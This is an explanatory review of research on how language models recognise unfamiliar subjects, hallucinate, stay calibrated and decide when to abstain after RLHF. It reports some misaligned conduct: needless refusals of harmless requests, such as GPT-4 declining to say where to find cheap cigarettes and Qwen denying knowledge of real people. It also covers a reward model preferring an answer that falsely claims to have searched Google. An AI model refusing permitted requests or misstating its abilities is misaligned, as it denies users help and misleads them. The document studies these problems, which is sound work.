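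The same signal affects how the network looks up facts. When a model completes a factual sentence, components called attention heads carry information about the subject from the tokens of its name to the position where the answer will go. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attended more to known names, and that strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names. An unfamiliar name therefore seems to make the model more likely to refuse and also to weaken its search for an answer.

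Steering had less effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name. The unsteered model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the known-name feature moved it only slightly further towards "yes". So a signal that affects whether the model refuses may have little effect on what it says about its own knowledge.

### A default towards declining

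Researchers used attribution graphs to trace how familiarity leads to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model from Anthropic. These graphs estimate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of other features and the probability of the output.

Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the prompt had no chat markers. It had no information about Batkin, so it guessed, as a good text predictor would. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no record of him.

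In the chat, the markers for the user's and the Assistant's turns activate a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is, so the model is inclined to decline by default. A person's name also activates features for unfamiliar names by default, which make a refusal more likely. Other features push the model to name a sport, but for Batkin the push towards refusal is stronger.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features specific to him, which activate features for known people and known answers. These suppress the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball" instead of refusing.

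The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But the traced circuit is probably only part of the mechanism, because activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' natural activity.

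The circuit also explains one kind of confident error, in which the model answers because a name is familiar, even though it doesn't know the answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name weakly activated the known-answer features, which held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy as well.

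*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong choice was the more famous of the two. One Claude model's error rate was 17% in those cases and 34% in the others. This doesn't contradict the explanation of the Karpathy error, because models have usually learned more facts about famous people. The risk should be highest for people whose names are familiar but whose work the model has learned little about, and comparing scientists by fame doesn't separate them from other people.

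### Do these signals hold up in other models?

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found a similar familiarity signal in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The signal was present even at 1.5 billion parameters and carried over between athletes, cities, writers and musicians. However, the smallest model often invented details in its answers about familiar people, a problem that fell steeply as model size increased to 11 billion parameters. If recognition develops before factual knowledge, small models should be especially prone to errors like the one about Karpathy.

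Other researchers began with false answers instead of unfamiliar names. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons, the individual units of a network, whose activity predicts that an instruction-tuned model is about to hallucinate. The same detection method worked on the corresponding base models, which suggests that these neurons acquired their role in pretraining. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the work and confirmed that the neurons predict errors and that suppressing them changes accuracy. But it found no neurons common to all three question sets it tested, and the selected neurons seemed to be samples from a larger group that behaves similarly. There is probably no small set of "hallucination neurons" that developers could switch off.

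A model may answer a question even when it has never encountered the subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with questions about invented subjects, such as which constellation contains the star "Bolo-03459", and one answer was Scorpius. The models invented answers more often for relations that a network can approximate by applying the same simple transformation to every subject, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This is likely because such a transformation produces a plausible answer for any subject, including one that doesn't exist.

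Current commercial models also sometimes claim to recognise invented people. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 14% to 20% of made-up names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for about 5%. When the researchers slightly altered a public figure's name, Gemini treated it as the real person 95% of the time and Claude 66% of the time. Some of those replies may be sensible, since a user who writes "Michael Joordan" has probably made a typo, but typos are a less plausible explanation for the claims about made-up names.

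*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The Karpathy error fits this description, because the model drew on a real association between him and the subject of the paper. However, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in one Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It separated them only moderately well, scoring 0.73 on the scale used in the table above. In ordinary text, the feature is active on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

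### Facts a model stores but doesn't state

A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a wrong answer when the network has stored the right one. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined how well a model knows the answer to a question as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

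The value of $K$ depends on how one scores the answers. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score can use the activity inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers better than any external score does.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The researchers compared two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

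| Way of scoring an answer | Highest-scoring answer | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes it | BMW | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks it | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5/8 |
| Probe of internal activity | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The full study tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe ranked answers better than every external score for each model and each type of question. Its average advantage over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

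"Knowledge" here means ranking answers correctly, which is weaker than being sure that one is right. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it less than a 50% chance of being right. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to any set of candidates that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%, so a large part of the difficulty is getting the model to produce the right answer.

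Gekhman and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell whether post-training made these facts harder to produce. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) suggests that post-training can have this effect. Within one model family, the base model scored 0.116 higher than the instruction-tuned version and did better on every type of fact. Facts that the base model could recall became very rare in the tuned version's answers. However, the researchers asked the base model to complete text and used a chat interface for the tuned one, so this difference in format may account for part of the gap. If the result holds for other model families, the Assistant's knowledge is narrower than the network's partly because of the training that created the Assistant.

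### Does post-training create the boundary?

Evidence from base models indicates that pretraining already produces a rough boundary between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and post-training then affects what the model does with it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three small chat models had almost the same overall accuracy, between 30% and 32%. Yet when they failed to answer questions about events after their training data ended, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the time and Qwen3 1.7B only about a third of the time. Probes trained to detect refusals tracked these differences, not accuracy. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models about people of varying prominence and similarly found that some often declined, while others never did and wrote confident biographies instead.

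A model can also have the signal without acting on it. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) considers a speaker who knows little about the cyclist Allan Peiper and could call him "an Australian" or just "a person", which is vague but true. Probes of the models' internal activity could distinguish known names from unknown ones, but the models still strongly preferred specific descriptions for the unknown names. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary information but lack a policy for using it.

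Post-training can supply such a policy, and a prompt can supply part of it. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, the text-completion system used examples with blank answers and a confidence threshold set on training data to decide when to leave an answer blank. Its F1 score for abstaining was 0.77, where 1 would mean that it abstained on all the right questions and no others.

Post-training connects existing parts of the model, but it also adds new ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found features that appear only after post-training, including one that is active when the model lacks access to information and another that is active when a request leaves out something necessary. Both concern what an assistant can do with a request, which is of little use to a base model. The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku probably also came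 from post-training, since it depends on the chat markers. However, the researchers only compared the finished model with and without those markers, and did not compare it with its base version.

Later training on new facts can also make a model worse at recognising what it still doesn't know. *SEAT* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B Instruct often declined to answer about facts it had not learned, and that its internal activity differed clearly between familiar facts and invented ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, this difference largely disappeared and the model answered assertively where it had previously declined.

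None of these studies isolates the effect of RLHF. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Gemma 2's developers included data that encouraged refusals, and Llama 3.1's developers also trained it to decline when it lacked knowledge. The models may therefore have learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar names largely from examples of refusals, whether or not their training also used rewards.

The link between what a model knows and when it declines to answer is imprecise. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* tested Gemma 4 12B, which declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 real but unknown ones, but also for 7 of 42 known ones. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models more accurate but also made them abstain needlessly more often, so a refusal doesn't always mean that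 the model lacks the answer.

A model's report about its knowledge may contradict its answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered that it did not know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model answered that it did not know when asked the question directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the model consistent in both cases.

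## Are a model's confidence and refusals more accurate after RLHF?

After post-training, a model usually assigns too high a probability to its answers. The confidence it states in words and its decisions to abstain can become more or less accurate, depending on what trainers rewarded. Rewarding only right answers leads models to attempt unanswerable questions, but a fairly small change in the training data and rewards can reverse this.

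### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

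$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. An invented set of 100 answers shows the calculation:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 (80%) | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 30 | 12 (40%) | 0.15 | 0.045 |

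The ECE is 0.12. This model is overconfident in every bin, but its confidence is still useful because its more confident answers are right more often. Another model might get the same 65 answers right and give 65% confidence to all 100. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help anyone pick out the wrong answers. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), takes this into account. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.216 and the second 0.228.

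Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to an answer or by a figure it writes, such as "90% sure". The model generates the written figure the same way it generates other text, so the figure may not match the probability.

### The first tests of RLHF models

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability the model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The average gap between the two, called the expected calibration error (ECE), was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. On the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams, the two versions did equally well on average. So the probabilities seem to have become less accurate while the answers stayed about as good. The report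 gives no calibration result for a model with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, so supervised fine-tuning may account for some of the change.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly calibrated but that raising its sampling temperature largely corrected this. A temperature of $T$ raises the odds between any two tokens to the power $1/T$. If a model gives one answer 99% and the only other answer 1%, the odds are 99 to 1. At $T = 2$ they fall to about 10 to 1, which lowers the 99% to 91%. If a single temperature corrects the whole model, RLHF has probably exaggerated the odds between answers without much changing how the answers rank. The raters' typicality bias described earlier would have this effect, and a temperature of $1 + \alpha/\beta$ would exactly cancel it for the odds between equally good answers.

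Bai and colleagues measured the calibration of their reward model instead. When they trained it only on helpfulness data, the gap between two answers' scores predicted very accurately how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. When they added harmlessness data, the reward model became slightly underconfident. But a reward model can predict raters' preferences well and still be wrong about facts.

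On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer admitted ignorance and the other was polished but misleading. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The better answer apologized for not knowing and suggested using Google. The worse one claimed to have searched Google and wrongly gave 270, the number of electors needed to win, as the total number. The reward model scored the worse answer much higher. Anthropic researchers had written that answer, while the reward model had been trained only on text written by models, so the example may make this error look more common in training than it is.

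### Calibration over meanings

Calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice tests because the whole answer is one token. It is harder to measure on open-ended questions because different texts, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%. They then checked whether that group's answer was right.

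They ran more than 650 such tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

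Nothing in pretraining refers to confidence about meanings, so this result needs explaining. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that miscalibration would leave an easy way to reduce the next-token loss. Suppose that a model gives 70% to its favoured answer on a certain kind of question, with one alternative, but that the favoured answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

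Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Training should find such improvements if they are easy for the network to learn, which requires that the network can estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to give each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement remains. They don't prove that real training finds these improvements, but they offer partial results and experiments in support.

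The argument covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as well as pretraining, because both use the next-token loss. It doesn't apply to models trained for reward or preference, which may or may not be calibrated. The cleanest test compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the third, which was trained with SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues say their results show that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, but this comparison used DPO. Their other instruction-tuned models were trained with various mixtures of methods, so the evidence about RLHF in the strict sense is weaker than that description implies.

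Calibration can also fail without any post-training. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school problems, the most common answer in 50 attempts was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the attempts than its accuracy warranted. This fits the theory, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it before starting.

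### Why rewards make a model overconfident

The same example shows what reward training does differently. Suppose that a calibrated model gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B on a kind of question where A is right 60% of the time, and that it can't tell these cases apart any better. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that chooses A with probability $x$ earns on average

$$0.6x + 0.4(1 - x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$$

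The reward is highest at $x = 1$, when the model always answers A. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for $p^*$ multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$, so the probability of A rises from 60% to about 92%. A is still right 60% of the time, but the model now answers correctly 58% of the time instead of 52%, because it gives its best guess more often. Users are better off, although the model's probability of A no longer estimates the chance that A is right.

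Overconfident probabilities are therefore partly a side effect of answering well. They also support the claim that a trained model's probabilities reflect how it tends to act more than what it predicts, just as a person can always bet on the more likely of two horses without believing that it will always win.

A model trained this way could still state its confidence accurately in words. In tests from 2023, the confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the calibration error. However, RLHF can also make stated confidence less accurate. Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality, and models state higher confidence after RLHF than before it.

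Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, asked OpenAI's reasoning models for answers and confidence scores on school mathematics. The o3 model was underconfident, with a calibration error of 24%. When Scale AI changed the prompt to ask o3 to explain its confidence score, o3 still gave no explanation, but it stopped giving scores below 50% and the error fell to 9%. Its accuracy didn't change. With the new prompt, o3 and o4-mini both got 96.9% of the problems right, but o3's average confidence was 90% and o4-mini's was 99%. So reward training doesn't always make models overstate their confidence, and the confidence a model states may depend as much on the prompt as on what the model knows.

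### Correcting a model's confidence afterwards

Developers can correct a model's confidence without retraining it. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of 100% on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After correction, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 4.8% on every benchmark tested. The corrected confidence was also useful for deciding when to abstain. For instance, rejecting every question with a corrected confidence under 90% would keep the error rate below about 10%.

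Adjusting the temperature alone doesn't always correct a model's confidence. In one test from *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-nano's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.446. Adjusting the temperature reduced this only to 0.327. Platt scaling, which can shift confidence up or down as well as stretch it, reduced the ECE to 0.007 and improved the Brier score from 0.348 to 0.102. But a model that was right 88.5% of the time and always stated 88.5% confidence would also have a Brier score of about 0.102, so these two scores can't show whether the corrected confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

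Such corrections normally need questions with known answers, but *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence as a guide instead. DeepSeek-V3 had an ECE of 6.7% on medical exam questions when guided by the much smaller Gemma 3 12B, which had an ECE of 4.4% itself. A base model's confidence can help correct a post-trained model, even one from a different developer. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) warns that better calibration may also lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

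In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe poor calibration after preference training as a problem across models and training methods. To address this, they fine-tune the model further, with one loss for understanding the question and another that directly penalises calibration error.

### Questions that have no answer

A calibrated model still has to decide when its confidence is too low to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 20 models, using 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a drug's prescribed dose per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention her weight. Others have a false premise, no known answer, or an answer that may have changed since the model's training. The researchers also made mathematics and science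 problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

Any reply that avoided a definite answer counted as abstaining, including one that pointed out the missing information. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical dataset. Among Llama models, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

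The researchers also compared successive versions of Tülu 3. SFT and DPO generally increased appropriate abstention, but SFT sharply reduced it on questions that lacked necessary context, possibly because the training data had few such questions. RLVR then reduced abstention. Because the RLVR version was trained from the DPO version, this is fairly direct evidence that rewarding verifiable answers can make a model less likely to decline to answer.

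The most widely quoted result is that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. It compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Both reasoning models were trained mainly to imitate written-out reasoning from other models, so the decline doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. It may still result indirectly from reinforcement learning used to train the models they imitated. Allowing s1.1 more reasoning raised its accuracy on mathematics and science, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

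These results have three limits. A small Llama model classified the replies, and its labels matched human ones 88% of the time. Most of the questions test whether a model can detect a defect in the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge, so a model might always ask for the dog's weight and still invent birthdays. Finally, the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to today's leading systems. The previous section described some 2026 models that still answer as if they recognise invented people, so the underlying problem hasn't disappeared.

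### Rewarding "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran the reinforcement learning themselves, which makes its effect easier to isolate. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. All four became much less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

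In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable variants and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the variants, for example by deleting a necessary fact. Each cell in the table shows the result of standard training first, then the result with the unanswerable problems included.

| Model | Refused unanswerable maths | Refused unanswerable factual questions | School maths right | AMC competition maths right |
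|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to refuse, even on factual questions, although they were trained only on mathematics. Accuracy fell slightly on school problems and more on the AMC competition, though that test has only 40 problems. The smallest model lost ten points on the competition and barely learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems.

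However, the factual test included only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. The answerable test questions were all mathematics, so the results don't show whether the models still answered ordinary factual questions. In manual checks, about 13% of the variants o3-mini produced were not valid unanswerable problems, so the training may have rewarded some refusals of solvable problems.

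The reward also doesn't teach a model to recognise its own ignorance. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability $u$ that a problem is unanswerable, and that it has a chance $p$ of solving the problem if it isn't. Answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average and refusing earns $u$, so refusing pays only when

$$u > (1 - u)\,p$$

If the problem is clearly solvable, $u$ is zero and even a wild guess scores at least as well as "I don't know". The reward for that phrase depends on the problem, even though the phrase sounds like a report on the speaker's knowledge. To make it reflect the model's knowledge, the scoring has to penalize wrong guesses, as in the threshold calculated earlier.

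Another approach is to reward accurate statements of confidence. Suppose the model writes a confidence $q$ with its answer, and let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. RLCR, a 2025 method, uses a reward of the form

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. The best strategy is therefore to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its real chance of success. Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't directly encourage accurate confidence.

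Trainers can also add confidence scores to the pairs of answers used to train the reward model, which can teach it to reward high confidence only when the answer is good. In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, RLHF with this kind of reward model gave a lower calibration error than standard RLHF across six datasets, with similar or better accuracy.

A single confidence score is less suitable for long answers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* instead aims to make readers' forecasts calibrated. In its example, an ordinary model confidently attributes a patient's symptoms to lack of exercise. A reader of the calibrated version assigns a 75% probability to this diagnosis and 25% to asthma, and can use these probabilities to decide on a test.

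### Declining questions a model can answer

Training against overconfidence can make a model claim ignorance too often. *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, a blog post by kalomaze, describes training Qwen3 8B to stop inventing details about made-up researchers. The reward model learned to prefer an admission of ignorance when the person was invented and a substantive answer when the person was well known. In the first attempts, which used unequal numbers of real and invented people and pushed for the highest possible reward, Qwen increasingly denied knowing real people as well.

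kalomaze then balanced the two groups and rewarded answers for scoring like typical good examples instead of scoring as high as possible. The model learned to question invented people without the earlier rise in false denials. This is an informal experiment on one small model, but it shows how a reward meant to teach the limits of a model's knowledge can teach a general habit of denial. The reward model was a single added layer that read Qwen's internal activity, so the network already had information that could separate the two groups. Whether the model used that information well depended on the details of training.

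Many refusals are not caused by ignorance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that RLHF can make a model refuse harmless requests or hedge too much. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 replied that it was programmed not to help people obtain illegal or harmful products. After OpenAI added rewards for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones, a later version noted the health risks and suggested places to look. The early reply sounds like a description of what the system can do, but both versions could presumably have listed shops.

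The same kind of training could make a model deny an ability it has. If its training examples include an assistant saying it can't search the web, the model may repeat this in a product that gives it a search tool. The fake Google search in Bai and colleagues' example is the opposite error, claiming an ability the model lacks, and their reward model gave it the higher score. Preference training corrects either error only if raters can tell what the system can do.

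The rate of needless refusals depends on the test. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, they were generally right to do so. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, discussed in the previous section, found that instruction tuning increased needless abstention. These results are compatible because a model can be right most times it abstains and still abstain needlessly more often than its base version.

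### Does the boundary follow knowledge or reward?

Reasoning models sometimes express doubt in their written reasoning and then give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that such models internally recognise when a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when not to answer made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, without many more mistaken abstentions.

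Shi and colleagues' experiment shows that rewards strongly affect how often a model refuses. Two copies of Qwen2.5 7B started with the same stored knowledge and went through nearly the same training, yet one refused 1% of the unanswerable mathematics problems and the other refused 81%. That gap is far too large to come from a difference in stored knowledge. The second copy still solved 88% of the school problems, so it was not refusing at random. It had learned to use information about the problem that the first copy did not use.

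The limits a model states depend on the network's evidence about whether it can answer and on how much the rewards let that evidence affect the reply. "I don't know" can be an accurate report if trainers reward admissions of ignorance that match the model's own success rate, but it is mostly a habit if they reward confident answers or blanket caution. Testers can check a given model by forcing it to answer the questions it declined. Its refusals track its knowledge if it gets nearly all of them wrong, but not if it does about as well as on the questions it chose to answer.

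## How much of the base model's behaviour remains?

In the refusal experiment just described, a small change in training had a large effect on behaviour. This may be because post-training mostly selects among things the base model can already do. The evidence supports this explanation for factual knowledge and conversational style, but researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning abilities. Counting changed tokens also understates how much whole answers change.

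### An assistant from a thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with good responses, using the ordinary next-token loss and no reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the others.

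Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of commercial assistants from 2023. They rated LIMA's responses as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. LIMA could also hold a conversation over several turns, even though its training data contained no such conversations, and adding 30 examples of them greatly improved this ability.

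These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so the crowdworkers preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. They also judged what they could see in a response, which favours good presentation. LIMA was weaker where it had little training data. Only 13 training examples involved harmful requests, and the model responded safely to six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on LIMA's examples with training on 1,000 examples from a specific task. The task-specific examples gave much better results on school mathematics and on questions that need several steps. Learning an assistant's style is therefore not enough to bring out everything a base model can do. But 1,000 worked problems could hardly teach a model mathematics from nothing, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that post-training teaches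 only style than against the idea that pretraining supplies the ability.

### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a chat model with its base model token by token. (This is not the Lin of *Six misconceptions about large language models*.) They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the chat model's answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token.

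The chat model's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models, in which the assistant was trained with SFT but not RLHF, gave similar results. In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were all the base model's first choices. The tokens the base model ranked low were often openings, connecting words and refusals, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot". The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Some studies also find that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

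This is good evidence that the facts in the chat model's answers came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that the two models behave alike, because the base model was always given an answer that the chat model had begun. Any good predictor should predict a helpful answer after "Thank you for asking! The". Given only the question, the base model might have repeated it or added new ones. At these rates, a 200-token answer contains about 45 tokens that were not the base model's first choice, including about 16 outside its top three, and any of these differences could have changed what the base model wrote next.

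The test also covers only text that the chat model writes, so it misses what the base model would have written but the chat model never does. Perplexity on other people's writing reveals these losses.

### An assistant without training

Lin and colleagues then tried to make base models act as assistants without changing their parameters. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens of text before the user's question. This text describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. OpenAI models scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average scores.

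| Model | Base, simple template | Base with URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | no figure | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The samples imitate ChatGPT's layout and OpenAI models did the scoring, so part of the improvement may reflect a bias towards that style. Human comparisons agreed with the automatic judgments 87.8% of the time, so this bias is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Lin and colleagues say that mathematics, programming and work as an agent may need further training.

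The URIAL result supports the view that the Assistant is largely a character the base model could already portray. After post-training, users don't have to describe that character each time, though the model can still drift out of it. Good answers in a chat also can't show that a model has stopped being a next-word predictor, because a base model prompted with URIAL is still predicting text, and it did about as well on ordinary requests as models that had been through RLHF.

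### More accurate when the answer is likely

Text prediction still seems to influence models after post-training, since their success at a mechanical task can depend on how probable the right answer is as a piece of writing. In *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as decoding a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

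Some of GPT-4's errors were fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Given a message that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also did better on more common tasks. It translated English into the usual form of Pig Latin correctly 42% of the time, and into a rarer form 23% of the time.

Invented numbers illustrate how prediction could cause the decoding errors. Suppose that the network's imperfect reading of the letters favours the right message over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but that, as English text, the wrong message is 100 times as probable as the right one. Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong message. Favouring likely words in this way helps a person read smudged handwriting, but it is harmful when the task has one exact answer.

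McCoy and colleagues' results show that RLHF had not removed the effect from GPT-4, but the researchers didn't test the base version, so we can't tell whether RLHF had weakened it.

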